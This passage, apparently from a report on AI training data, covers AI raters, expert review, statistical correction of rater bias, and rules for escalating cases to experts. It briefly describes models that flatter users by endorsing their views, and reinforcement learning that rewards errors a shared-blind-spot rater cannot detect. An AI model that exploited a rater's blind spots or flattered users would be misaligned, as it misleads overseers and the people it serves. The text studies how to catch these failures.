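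Rubrics have since become much more specific than a list of principles. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine things a chatbot may do when it replies to someone in distress, such as calling the person's feelings understandable or agreeing with their view of who is to blame. An AI rater then applies their definitions, making thousands of small decisions about whether each behaviour is present and, if so, how strong it is on a scale from 1 to 4.

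### Extending a small set of human labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe how people's labels on a small set of comparisons can steer the labeling of a very large one. The researchers, at the company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets and kept 26 million to train reward models. The first stage covered about a million pairs, in eight rounds:

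1. A language model writes notes on each pair. They cover the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want from the response, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. Annotators verify a small, varied set of pairs and correct the notes. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code. They may consult AI, but they may not leave the decision to it.
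3. The researchers train a reward model on pairs that language models labelled, and test it on the pairs that people verified.
4. They look for new pairs similar to the ones in the test. They fetch eight if the reward model chose the wrong response, four if it gave the right one a probability of 60%, and one if it gave 95%.
5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers combine the votes, and the next round begins.

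The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. If a pair's existing label matched the reward model's preference, it was kept. Otherwise, language models determined the label. A further filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. About 5 million pairs passed it with no new labeling, because their original labels matched the preferences of both this model and at least one of the other judges.

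The largest standard model in the series, with 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks the researchers used. They also reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards.

Liu and colleagues ran two smaller, single-round experiments to find out which part of the procedure mattered. Each started from a reward model trained on the initial data.

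| Who checked the added pairs | Change in average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Language models alone | +0.1 |
| People | +2.3 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| People who saw only the conversation and the two responses | +0.4 |
| People who also had the model's notes | +1.1 |
| People with the notes, search engines and AI tools | +3.2 |

People did better than models in the first experiment, but in the second, people who saw only the text did hardly better than the language models had. Most of the gain came from giving annotators guidance, tools and a duty to look things up. Showing the language models similar human-verified pairs also improved results by 0.9 points over labeling without them. These results cover one round, and the researchers suggest that their AI raters may have been too weak, so stronger models might do better alone.

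The second stage can miss a labelling error when the reward model shares the label's bias, and the benchmark scores don't rule this out. Suppose the antidepressant pair arrives with a label that favours the confident timetable. A reward model that has learned to score confident answers highly will favour it too, so the label will be kept. The model trained only on human-verified pairs would score the other answer higher only if the annotators had looked up tapering, or something close to it, often enough for the model to learn from it.

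### Comparing an AI rater with experts

The basic test of an AI rater is how often it agrees with experts on held-out cases, which nobody used to train the rater or write its instructions. That rate needs to be compared with how often the experts agree with one another. If two pharmacists agree on 80% of cases, a rater that agrees with each of them on 79% is about as good as a third pharmacist. A rater that agrees with them on 95% of an easier set of cases may be worse than a pharmacist.

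A model rater can have high overall agreement with experts and still be unreliable on one topic. If it agrees with them on 95% of 900 everyday conversations and 60% of 100 conversations about medication, its overall agreement is 91.5%. The developer needs the agreement rate for each topic to see that the rater shouldn't judge conversations about medication on its own.

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined how far a model's ratings can be trusted for different types of judgment. Six physicians and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rated 300 answers to real patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by AI. On whether an answer was correct and whether it was relevant, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The physicians agreed much less on whether an answer communicated the risks, so their ratings gave GPT-4o no steady standard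 to match. Their agreement about whole answers, measured by a variant of kappa, was 0.74 for correctness but only 0.24 for risks, which are largely what the antidepressant question is about.

AI raters can also judge more accurately than the people they replace. Chi and colleagues had two AI raters apply their nine-part rubric to 8,930 replies that a GPT-5.6 model wrote to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. Both raters agreed substantially with clinically trained annotators. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the replies that both clinically trained annotators judged to endorse the user's version of events. Lay raters also found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies endorsed more and offered fewer other ways of seeing the situation. Endorsement is close to the flattery that ordinary annotators tend to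 reward, so more lay labels would probably not have fixed this, but a good rubric did, at least for measurement.

The advantage holds on many tasks with checkable answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small and by now dated model, with more than 420 online participants. On questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The model's accuracy ranged from 86.7% on one set of factual questions to 19.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The participants scored 12.5% on that exam. They did slightly better than the model on only one of the eight sets, in which they had to detect a hidden agenda. The participants weren't specialists, so the result is weak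 evidence about whether a model could replace an expert such as a pharmacist.

### Correcting the AI rater's average

A rater with known errors can still help estimate how often something happens. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends correcting for AI raters' bias instead of trying to build a perfect rater. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this correction with a small set of expert labels.

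Suppose an AI rater marks 8% of 100,000 replies as bad. Experts label another 500, drawn at random from the same source. The AI rater marks 8% of those as bad as well, but the experts mark 11%. The correction subtracts the rater's average error on the 500 from its rate on the large set:

corrected rate = 8% − (8% − 11%) = 11%

Here the estimate equals the experts' own rate, because the AI rater's figure was the same on both sets. If it had marked 9% of the 500, that would suggest the sample happened to contain fewer bad replies than usual, and the estimate would rise to 8% − (9% − 11%) = 10%.

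The uncertainty depends on how often the AI rater and the experts disagree about individual replies, which the two percentages don't reveal. The experts marked 55 of the 500 as bad and the AI rater marked 40. Those 40 might all be among the 55, or only some of them might. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the estimate as

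p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

where *p* is the AI rater's rate (0.08), *n* the number of replies it judged alone (100,000), *d* the share of expert-labelled replies on which the two disagree, *b* the gap between their rates (0.03) and *m* the number of expert labels (500). The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Three possible patterns of disagreement give these margins:

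| Bad replies the AI rater caught, of 55 | False alarms | Disagreement | Margin around 11% | Margin with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 3% | ±1.5 points | ±1.5 points |
| 30 | 10 | 7% | ±2.3 points | ±2.2 points |
| 20 | 20 | 11% | ±2.9 points | ±2.6 points |

The 500 expert labels alone would give a margin of ±2.7 points. With a good rater, the 100,000 extra judgments narrow the range from 8.3–13.7% to 9.5–12.5%. With the worst of the three raters, the plain method gives a slightly wider margin than the expert labels alone. The tuned version avoids this by giving the AI rater's judgments less weight when they track the experts poorly. Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, no other estimator of this kind is more precise in large samples. An older correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, estimates the rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate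 separately. It also gives an estimate of 11%, but its margin in the middle row would be ±3.6 points.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 expert labels. Having the AI rater judge a million replies instead of 100,000 would barely change the margin of error, and halving it would take about 2,000 expert labels. *The RAT* (2026) reports a similar limit for systems that look up documents before they answer. It supplemented 200 human labels with up to 5,000 from gpt-4o-mini, an older, weak judge with many false positives, and found that the model's labels couldn't replace even a modest amount of human annotation.

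Without correction, the company would have reported 8% with a margin of only ±0.2 points, a range that doesn't contain the right answer.

The method has two limits that matter for layered checking. Its 500 cases must be a random sample, so a company can't reuse the hard cases that annotators escalated to experts, because bad replies are probably far more common among them. It also corrects only the average, leaving errors in the individual labels. In the middle row, the AI rater would miss about 5,000 of some 11,000 bad replies in the large set and wrongly flag about 2,000 good ones. A manager deciding whether to release the model can use the corrected 11%, but a reward model trained on the individual labels would still learn from all of these roughly 7,000 mistakes.

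The correction is also specific to one AI rater judging one model's replies, so the developer needs new expert labels whenever either model changes. Suppose a new version of the chatbot writes just as many bad replies, but in a style the rater is worse at catching, and the flagged share drops from 8% to 5%. Adding the old correction of 3 points gives 8%, down from 11%, and the company would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had improved.

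### A test of research judgment

AI raters do much worse where experts rely on judgment that is hard to write down. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

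The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would match these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing.

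Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this kind of judgment, so general ability doesn't seem to be enough for it.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so small differences between models mean little. The human figure of 77% is also an estimate, because for many pairs no second researcher had scored both proposals and scores from different people had to be combined. On the 50 pairs where one person had scored both, agreement was 83%. The test pairs are also unusually clear, since before discussion and filtering the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes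 each. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would pay off.

The results by type of case are more informative than the overall accuracy. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, the model was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. This is probably because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the rubric told them not to. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A developer could therefore fix part of the problem by changing what the rater is given.

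### Biases and shared blind spots

Many errors by AI raters are systematic. In *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Chen and colleagues note that AI raters tend to give similar verdicts across cases and to avoid the ends of a scale, so a very bad response may get a merely poor score.

Style also misleads reward models. RM-Bench, a benchmark used in the Skywork study, includes pairs where style favours the better answer and pairs where it favours the worse one. A leading open reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 92.1% on the first kind and 54.0% on the second, barely better than guessing. The study's new 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% and 86.5%, so better data greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it.

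Some of these problems have simple remedies. Developers can show the rater each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. They can also have it judge an answer sentence by sentence, which Bologna and colleagues suggest may counteract a bias related to length.

Blind spots that the rater shares with the model it rates are harder to find. If both learned from the same unreliable web pages that two weeks is long enough to come off an antidepressant, the model will write a two-week timetable and the rater will approve it. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by rewarding the errors the rater can't detect. Xu and colleagues list shared blind spots among the main weaknesses of AI oversight, along with poor calibration, where a model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

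The usual defence is to use one or more different models as raters. Chi and colleagues used models from Alibaba and Anthropic to rate replies from an OpenAI model. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If two raters each miss 10% of bad replies independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% still do. Independence is often doubtful. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on a popular reward-model benchmark were either derived from the same base model or trained on very similar data. Agreement among such models is weak evidence that they are right. Only people with outside knowledge, or a check against facts, can reveal the errors they all miss.

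### Whether AI help makes human reviewers more accurate

Leaving the final verdict to a person guards against these errors only if that person can tell when the AI is wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested this on the questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Some participants answered alone, and others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions used for the final results, seeing the model's answers and explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, less than one question below the assisted participants.

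Most of the improvement came from people accepting good advice. The model's help raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when its answer was right, but when its answer was wrong the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The participants became about as accurate as the model but not good at catching its mistakes, which is the purpose of a human check on an AI rater.

Another kind of help was to have the model split each question into smaller ones and ask people to answer those it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 10 points on factual searches, but did not rise on detecting deception. The researchers think this was because the smaller questions were about what a conversation said, when people needed to judge whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

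AI help can also make reviewers less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims with help from a model. When they saw its verdict together with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the cases the model got wrong. Showing them the model's confidence as well didn't prevent this. Showing two outputs that argued for different verdicts seemed to reduce the problem, perhaps because the raters then had to choose between the arguments.

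These results seem to clash with the Skywork experiment, in which annotators with AI tools produced the most useful labels. Differences in set-up may explain this. Skywork's annotators had to look up facts themselves and were responsible for the final judgment, while participants in the other two studies mostly read a model's argument for an answer. Skywork also evaluated the reward model trained on the labels and didn't test whether annotators could spot an AI tool's errors.

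Deferring to the AI rater is especially harmful when reviewers' labels are used to measure its accuracy. Suppose its only errors on the 500 expert-labelled replies are 15 bad replies it marked as fine. If the experts see its verdicts first and accept 10 of those 15, they will mark 9% of the replies as bad instead of 11%. The corrected estimate falls to 9%, but its margin shrinks from ±1.5 points to ±0.9 because the experts and the AI rater disagree less, so the company would be more confident in a less accurate estimate. Experts who label cases for this purpose should therefore record their own verdicts before they see the model's.

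## Deciding which cases go to experts

Experts can check only a small share of cases, so a developer has to choose which ones they see. Wrong labels are found only when somebody checks them, so developers rely on triggers, which are signs that a case should go to a more expert or more senior layer. Common triggers are a sensitive topic, a flag from the annotator, disagreement among annotators or models, and a model's low confidence.

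### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth paying for if the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. Let L be the loss from a wrong label, *e* the chance that the lower layer is wrong, *x* the chance that the expert is wrong, and *c* the cost of the review. The rule is then

escalate if L × (e − x) > c

Suppose a wrong label on the antidepressant question costs the developer $50. Lay annotators get such questions wrong 35% of the time, while a pharmacist gets them wrong 10% of the time and charges $8 per review. Her review saves an expected $50 × 0.25, or $12.50, which is more than her fee, so the case should go to her. For a choice between two birthday poems, where a wrong label might cost $1, an $8 review would cost more than it could save. Nobody can estimate the cost of a single wrong label exactly, because its effect mixes with those of thousands of other labels.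 Rough estimates still help identify cases where an error is likely but a review isn't justified, because the error hardly matters or the expert would make it too.

An early version of the rule comes from pattern recognition. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) worked out when a program that classifies patterns should decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarizes the result as declining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of declining. Chow's rule is the formula above with an expert who is never wrong. With the pharmacist's figures, it would escalate every case with more than a 16% (8/50) chance of error. Allowing for her own errors raises that threshold to 26%.

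The rule also depends on accurate values of *e*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, an AI rater that is overconfident about medicines would need a stricter threshold for questions about them than for everyday questions.

An expert's error rate also varies from case to case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer, which trains a model to answer some cases and hand others to the next decision-maker, taking into account how well that decision-maker handles them. They prove that the method reduces to ordinary rejection if the decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every case. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting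 them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when reviews are free, the best policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can specialise in cases the expert handles badly. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that such a model will be weak on the cases meant for experts, which is dangerous when the experts are unavailable.

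A simple confidence threshold is often good enough. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that it is optimal if the second judge has the same error rate on every case. They find that it can fail when the second judge is a specialist who is good at only some cases, when the labels are noisy, or when the cases have changed since training. All three situations are common in annotation. For example, a pharmacist may be the right expert for questions about medication, but should not be sent a doubtful case about poetry.

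Experts' hours are also limited. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, capping the share of deferred cases is equivalent to charging some fixed price for each deferred case. A developer whose experts can review 2,000 cases can therefore rank the cases by L × (e − x) and send them the top 2,000.

With several experts, the best assignment depends on everyone's workload. Suppose a pharmacist and a family doctor each have time for one more case. On a tapering question, the pharmacist is wrong 5% of the time and the doctor 10%. On a rare drug interaction, the figures are 5% and 40%. Taken separately, both cases would go to the pharmacist. The expected number of errors is 0.45 if she takes the tapering question and the doctor takes the interaction, and 0.15 if they swap.

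Alves and colleagues solved a larger version of this problem for fraud detection. They trained a model to predict when each analyst would be right, using only one analyst's decision per past case, and then searched for the assignment that would minimize the cost of errors within everyone's capacity. This cut that cost by an average of 8.4%, though the nine analysts were simulated. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how to learn who is good at what during the work, which would suit a team with new members.

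Most evidence for these methods comes from outside AI training. Mozannar and Sontag, for instance, tested their method on photographs, offensive posts and chest X-rays, with simulated experts for the X-rays. They also cite content moderation at Facebook, where an algorithm removes obvious violations and people screen the rest. The savings may not carry over to AI training because a training label, unlike a moderator's or radiologist's decision, matters mainly through its combined effect with many others.

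### Topic rules and annotators' own flags

A topic rule sends every conversation about certain subjects, such as self-harm, medicines or weapons, to a specialist, however sure the annotator is. It selects cases where L is large. It would send the antidepressant question to a specialist even if the annotator, a second annotator and an AI rater all rated the two-week timetable highly. None of the other triggers would do so in that case.

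A rule that sends listed subjects to experts misses conversations that don't obviously concern one of them. A user may ask for a short story in which a character throws away her pills, or write about "coming off my tablets" without naming a drug. The rule also misses serious errors in subjects that nobody listed, such as a tenant's deadline for contesting an eviction. Within the listed subjects, it sends experts many easy cases. If 5% of 100,000 judgments concern medicines, the rule alone produces 5,000 reviews, so developers will often need to combine it with another trigger.

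Annotators can flag problems that no automatic signal would catch, such as two guidelines that contradict each other or a user who seems to be a child. However, they can flag only the problems they notice.

### Disagreement among annotators and among models

Disagreement among annotators reveals close calls, ambiguous instructions and individual slips, but detecting it takes at least two labels per case. Mistakes that annotators share tend to go unnoticed. If 73% of lay annotators prefer the confident timetable, three of them will all choose it 39% of the time, and the case will look settled. If 95% prefer it, that figure rises to 86%. Annotators also disagree over matters of taste, which are not for a pharmacist to settle.

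A cheaper variant compares one person's judgment with one model's. In literature screening, researchers read abstracts to decide which studies belong in a review. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that flags from language models revealed human errors that could have excluded relevant evidence.

Comparing several models costs less still, but their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap among accurate models and among those from the same developer or with the same base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

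The same results are more encouraging for escalation. The majority was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%. At least one model was therefore right on about nine in ten of the questions the majority got wrong. A rule that escalated every question on which a model disagreed with the majority would have caught those errors, but it would also have escalated many questions that the majority got right. A developer who runs three models will also see fewer dissenters than one who runs 15.

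Another check looks for contradictions, since a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this check misses errors that models share and make consistently, because those errors produce no contradiction.

### Low confidence

A confidence trigger accepts a model's verdict when the model's confidence is above a threshold and escalates the rest. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested one with JEV, a cheap model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Cases below the threshold went to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of responses, this arrangement escalated 31% of cases, was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. On two new sets of harder questions, it escalated 74% of cases and matched GPT-6's accuracy.

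Sending only low-confidence cases to experts misses the errors a judge makes with high confidence. On pairs of responses, 12% to 21% of JEV's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25% to 41% of GPT-6's. Low confidence can therefore flag a smaller share of errors for a more accurate judge. Confidence was also less informative when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. On those pairs, a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one 76% of the time, compared with 84% when the styles matched. The antidepressant case fits this pattern because its worse answer is the more detailed one.

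Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, are less optimistic about JEV. They compared it with three low-priced language models on 5,003 judgments of essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other texts. On JEV's most confident errors, the other models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Escalating JEV's doubtful cases to these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. More expensive models from the same companies did no better. Some of these "errors" may reflect a stricter reading of the criteria, since the models tended to give lower grades than the human raters did.

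Both studies escalated cases to another model, and both found that this reduced cost more than it improved accuracy. A second judge improves accuracy only on cases that it gets right and the first judge gets wrong. A pharmacist who has seen patients go through withdrawal may well be right on cases that all the models get wrong, but neither study tested people as the second judge.

Other designs try to make human review rarer or safer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes that a model with low confidence first search the web for evidence and flag the case for a person only if its confidence stays low. A search for guidance on tapering might settle the antidepressant case without a pharmacist. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a method that passes cases along a chain of models and guarantees a level of agreement with human judgments. This guarantee doesn't protect against mistakes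 that the people share.

### Using disputed cases to improve the instructions

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used transcripts of mathematics tutoring to test ways of turning experts' judgments into better instructions for the lower layers. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook, a set of written definitions for 29 things a tutor might do, such as giving a hint. The researchers started from its earliest version and tested how much a few hours of expert time could improve it.

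Six language models from different companies used the early codebook to label 6,595 statements by tutors. For each statement, the researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the six votes, on a scale from 0 when all the models agree to 1 when all six differ. A 5–1 split scores 0.25, a 3–3 split 0.39 and a 2–2–2 split 0.61. They then gave the experts three different tasks:

- In the editing task, experts saw each original definition beside an AI-written revision based on the disputed cases. They could accept, reject or rewrite it.
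- In the question task, they answered six AI-written questions per label about where its boundaries lay. They did not see the transcripts or the models' votes.
- In the labeling task, they saw a disputed statement within its conversation, chose a label and wrote down their reasons. They did not see what the models had chosen.

For the labeling task, the researchers picked 12 labels from across the range of disagreement and ten statements for each. They favoured statements that the models had confused with many different labels, and broke ties by choosing those with higher entropy. Each expert judged 60 of the 120 statements. A language model then rewrote the codebook from the experts' input. To test each version, the researchers had the six original models use it to label 4,032 other statements on which the experts had already agreed.

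| How the codebook was revised | Time per expert | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not revised | none | 53.4% |
| By AI alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited AI revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered AI questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases with reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| By experts over six months | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate for the whole project, including thousands of annotations, not just the codebook. Most of the gain came on the labels that had caused the most disagreement. On those, the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false labels where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.30 to 0.57.

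Editing the AI's revised definitions achieved almost nothing. The model that wrote them had no information about which side of a disputed boundary the experts would take, and it is hard to spot an error in a plausible definition just by reading it. The experts made their knowledge explicit by judging real cases.

The study involved one project and two experts, who had already spent six months learning the task and did the labeling last. A pharmacist new to a rubric would probably need more than three hours. The experts did not label and explain randomly chosen statements for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing disputed ones. A separate check on 825 statements supports using disagreement as the trigger, since the models' accuracy fell as their disagreement rose. Even with the best codebook, the models' labels differed from the experts' on 35%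 of statements.

### Sending comparisons to people or to AI

Preference data raises the same problem on a larger scale. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 comparisons with both human and AI labels. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of these labels, and used it to decide which comparisons should go to people. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures scored 7% to 13% better on RewardBench, a standard test, than those trained on human or AI labels alone. Prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels. A topic rule that escalates only the most alarming cases may therefore miss those where human labels help most. One possible reason is that blatantly dangerous requests are easy for a model to judge.

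*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to choose which cases people label. GPT-4o first labels every pair of responses, and the reward model is trained on those labels. The researchers then sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores agree with GPT-4o's choice. They keep the labels where the two clearly agree, reverse those where they strongly disagree, and send people some of the uncertain cases in between. They train the next reward model on the most reliable AI labels and the human labels, repeating the human labels several times to give them more weight. After a few rounds, agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on one dataset, with people labeling 6% of the pairs, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on another, with people labeling 7%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs produced only marginal gains.

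Choosing the right cases was not enough. When Xu and colleagues gave human labels no extra weight and kept the doubtful AI labels, five rounds on the first dataset raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With both measures in place, it reached 87.7%. The automatic reversals are a risk, however, because a reward model that scores confident timetables highly could reverse a correct label on the antidepressant pair without anyone checking it.

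Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, compared several triggers on the same data. A small model predicted which of two responses each simulated user would prefer, and each trigger selected 20% of the predictions to replace with the true answers. The scores below are for one collection of users and measure how close the resulting labels were to the truth, with 100 being perfect.

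| How the 20% were chosen | Label quality |
|---|---|
| No true answers bought | 81.9 |
| At random | 85.5 |
| Where the small model was least sure | 86.8 |
| Where three stronger models disagreed with one another | 87.4 |
| Where the stronger models expected the small model to be most wrong | 90.4 |
| With all the answers known in advance | 96.8 |

Choosing cases by the small model's own uncertainty was hardly better than choosing at random. The most successful practical method could also catch confident errors. It treats the stronger models' average probability as the true probability and calculates the small model's expected squared error. If the small model gives the first response a probability of 95% and the stronger models give it 40%, the expected error is 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.95², or 0.54. A prediction of 50% always has an expected error of 0.25. So a person reviews a confident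 prediction that the stronger models contradict before reviewing an uncertain one.

The method depends on the stronger models being right where the small one is wrong, and Rao and Callison-Burch's results cast doubt on that for harder judgments. The users' preferences were also synthetic. Ding and colleagues also show that the choice of cases determines whose views the training data represents accurately. When they gave double weight to a group of users that made up a tenth of the population, more than a third of the human labels went to that group, and label quality fell for others.

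In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) requested feedback on only the most uncertain actions in simple games and a simulation of blood glucose control. Learning was faster on most tasks, but the crowd giving feedback was also simulated.

### A budget of 2,000 reviews

Suppose annotators and AI raters make 100,000 judgments, 10% of them wrong, and experts have time to check 2,000 and correct every error they see. If the experts check a random sample, they will find about 200 errors. If a trigger selects cases that are wrong 35% of the time, they will find 700, or 3.5 times as many. That still leaves 9,300 of the 10,000 errors uncorrected, and even a perfect trigger would leave 8,000.

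Correcting labels one by one therefore can't clean a dataset of this size. Corrections help more when they are used to change the instructions, as He and colleagues did, or to retrain the model that labels the rest, as Xu and colleagues did.

The developer should still spend part of the budget on random checks of unflagged cases. Reviewing flagged cases never reveals confident errors, because a confidence threshold doesn't escalate them. If JEV's figures applied here, between 1,200 and 2,100 of the 10,000 errors would have a confidence of 0.9 or more. The developer also can't infer the error rate among the other 98,000 cases from the 35% rate among flagged ones. The unflagged cases contain 9,300 errors, or 9.5%, but the developer would have to check some of them to estimate that rate.

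Suppose the experts check 1,800 flagged cases and 200 random unflagged ones. They will find about 630 errors in the first group and 19 in the second, 51 fewer than if they had checked only flagged cases. But the random sample lets the developer estimate the error rate among unflagged cases at about 9.5%, plus or minus roughly 4.1 points at 95% confidence. At that rate, between about 5,300 and 13,300 errors remain in the data.

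| Random checks, out of 2,000 | Errors found | Margin on the unflagged error rate | Highest plausible rate of an error the checks never find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | unknown | unknown |
| 200 | 649 | ±4.1 points | 1.5% |
| 500 | about 570 | ±2.6 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 445 | ±1.8 points | 0.3% |

Two hundred checks are enough to discover that a trigger is failing badly, for instance that 20% of unflagged labels are wrong when the developer had assumed 5%, but too few to detect a rise from 9% to 11%. If none of the 200 contains dangerous medical advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or nearly 1,500 cases. If medicines come up in 1% of unflagged cases, a simple random sample of 200 will include about two of them, so a developer who worries about medicines should draw a separate random sample from those conversations.

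Combining the checks with AI ratings, as in prediction-powered inference, can narrow the margin of error. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of ratings of each kind a developer needs, based on how well the AI ratings predict the human ones. Developers need to repeat random checks whenever the model changes, as with the expert labels in that method.

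### Why annotators may not raise a flag

Annotators' flags depend on working conditions more than the other triggers do. In the escalation rule, one organisation weighs both the loss L and the cost *c*, but in practice the developer suffers the loss from a wrong label, while the annotator often bears part of the cost of flagging it. If writing up a concern takes five unpaid minutes, an annotator on $20 an hour gives up $1.67 per flag. An annotator whose manager counts completed tasks may also lose standing for being slow. The Google raters who had 15 minutes per task and could no longer skip subjects they didn't know had little reason to spend any of that time reporting doubts.

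Unclear criteria make this worse. OpenAI instructs its contractors to escalate potential safety concerns, but one contractor may escalate any mention of medication and another only an overdose. The first sends experts many harmless questions, while the second sends them very little. If the results on tutoring transcripts carry over, examples of what to escalate and what not to escalate would probably help more than a broader definition.

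Developers could measure how often annotators fail to flag cases that need an expert by planting such cases among their tasks. If annotators flag 12 of 40 planted cases, they are missing about 70% of what they should escalate. Developers could also remove the most obvious penalties for flagging by paying the same for a flagged task as for a finished one and stopping the timer while the annotator explains the problem. AI companies rarely publish figures on flags, so we can only guess how much these changes would help.

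More flags are useful only if experts can review them. If annotators flag 250 cases a day and experts review 200, after 20 working days 1,000 cases are waiting, and a newly flagged case waits five days for review. A training run that starts before these cases are reviewed will either use the doubtful labels or leave the cases out. Leaving them out avoids the wrong labels but also removes the hardest medical questions from the training data.

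Annotators also need to hear what happened to the cases they flagged. Without a reply, an annotator can't tell whether the pharmacist agreed, disagreed or never saw the case. Some will stop flagging, and others will keep sending the same harmless type of question, which lengthens the queue.

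## Expert review: what specialists add and how reliable they are

Correcting cases one at a time changes little, so AI companies hire specialists to write instructions, examples and tests as well as to check difficult outputs.

### What specialists do

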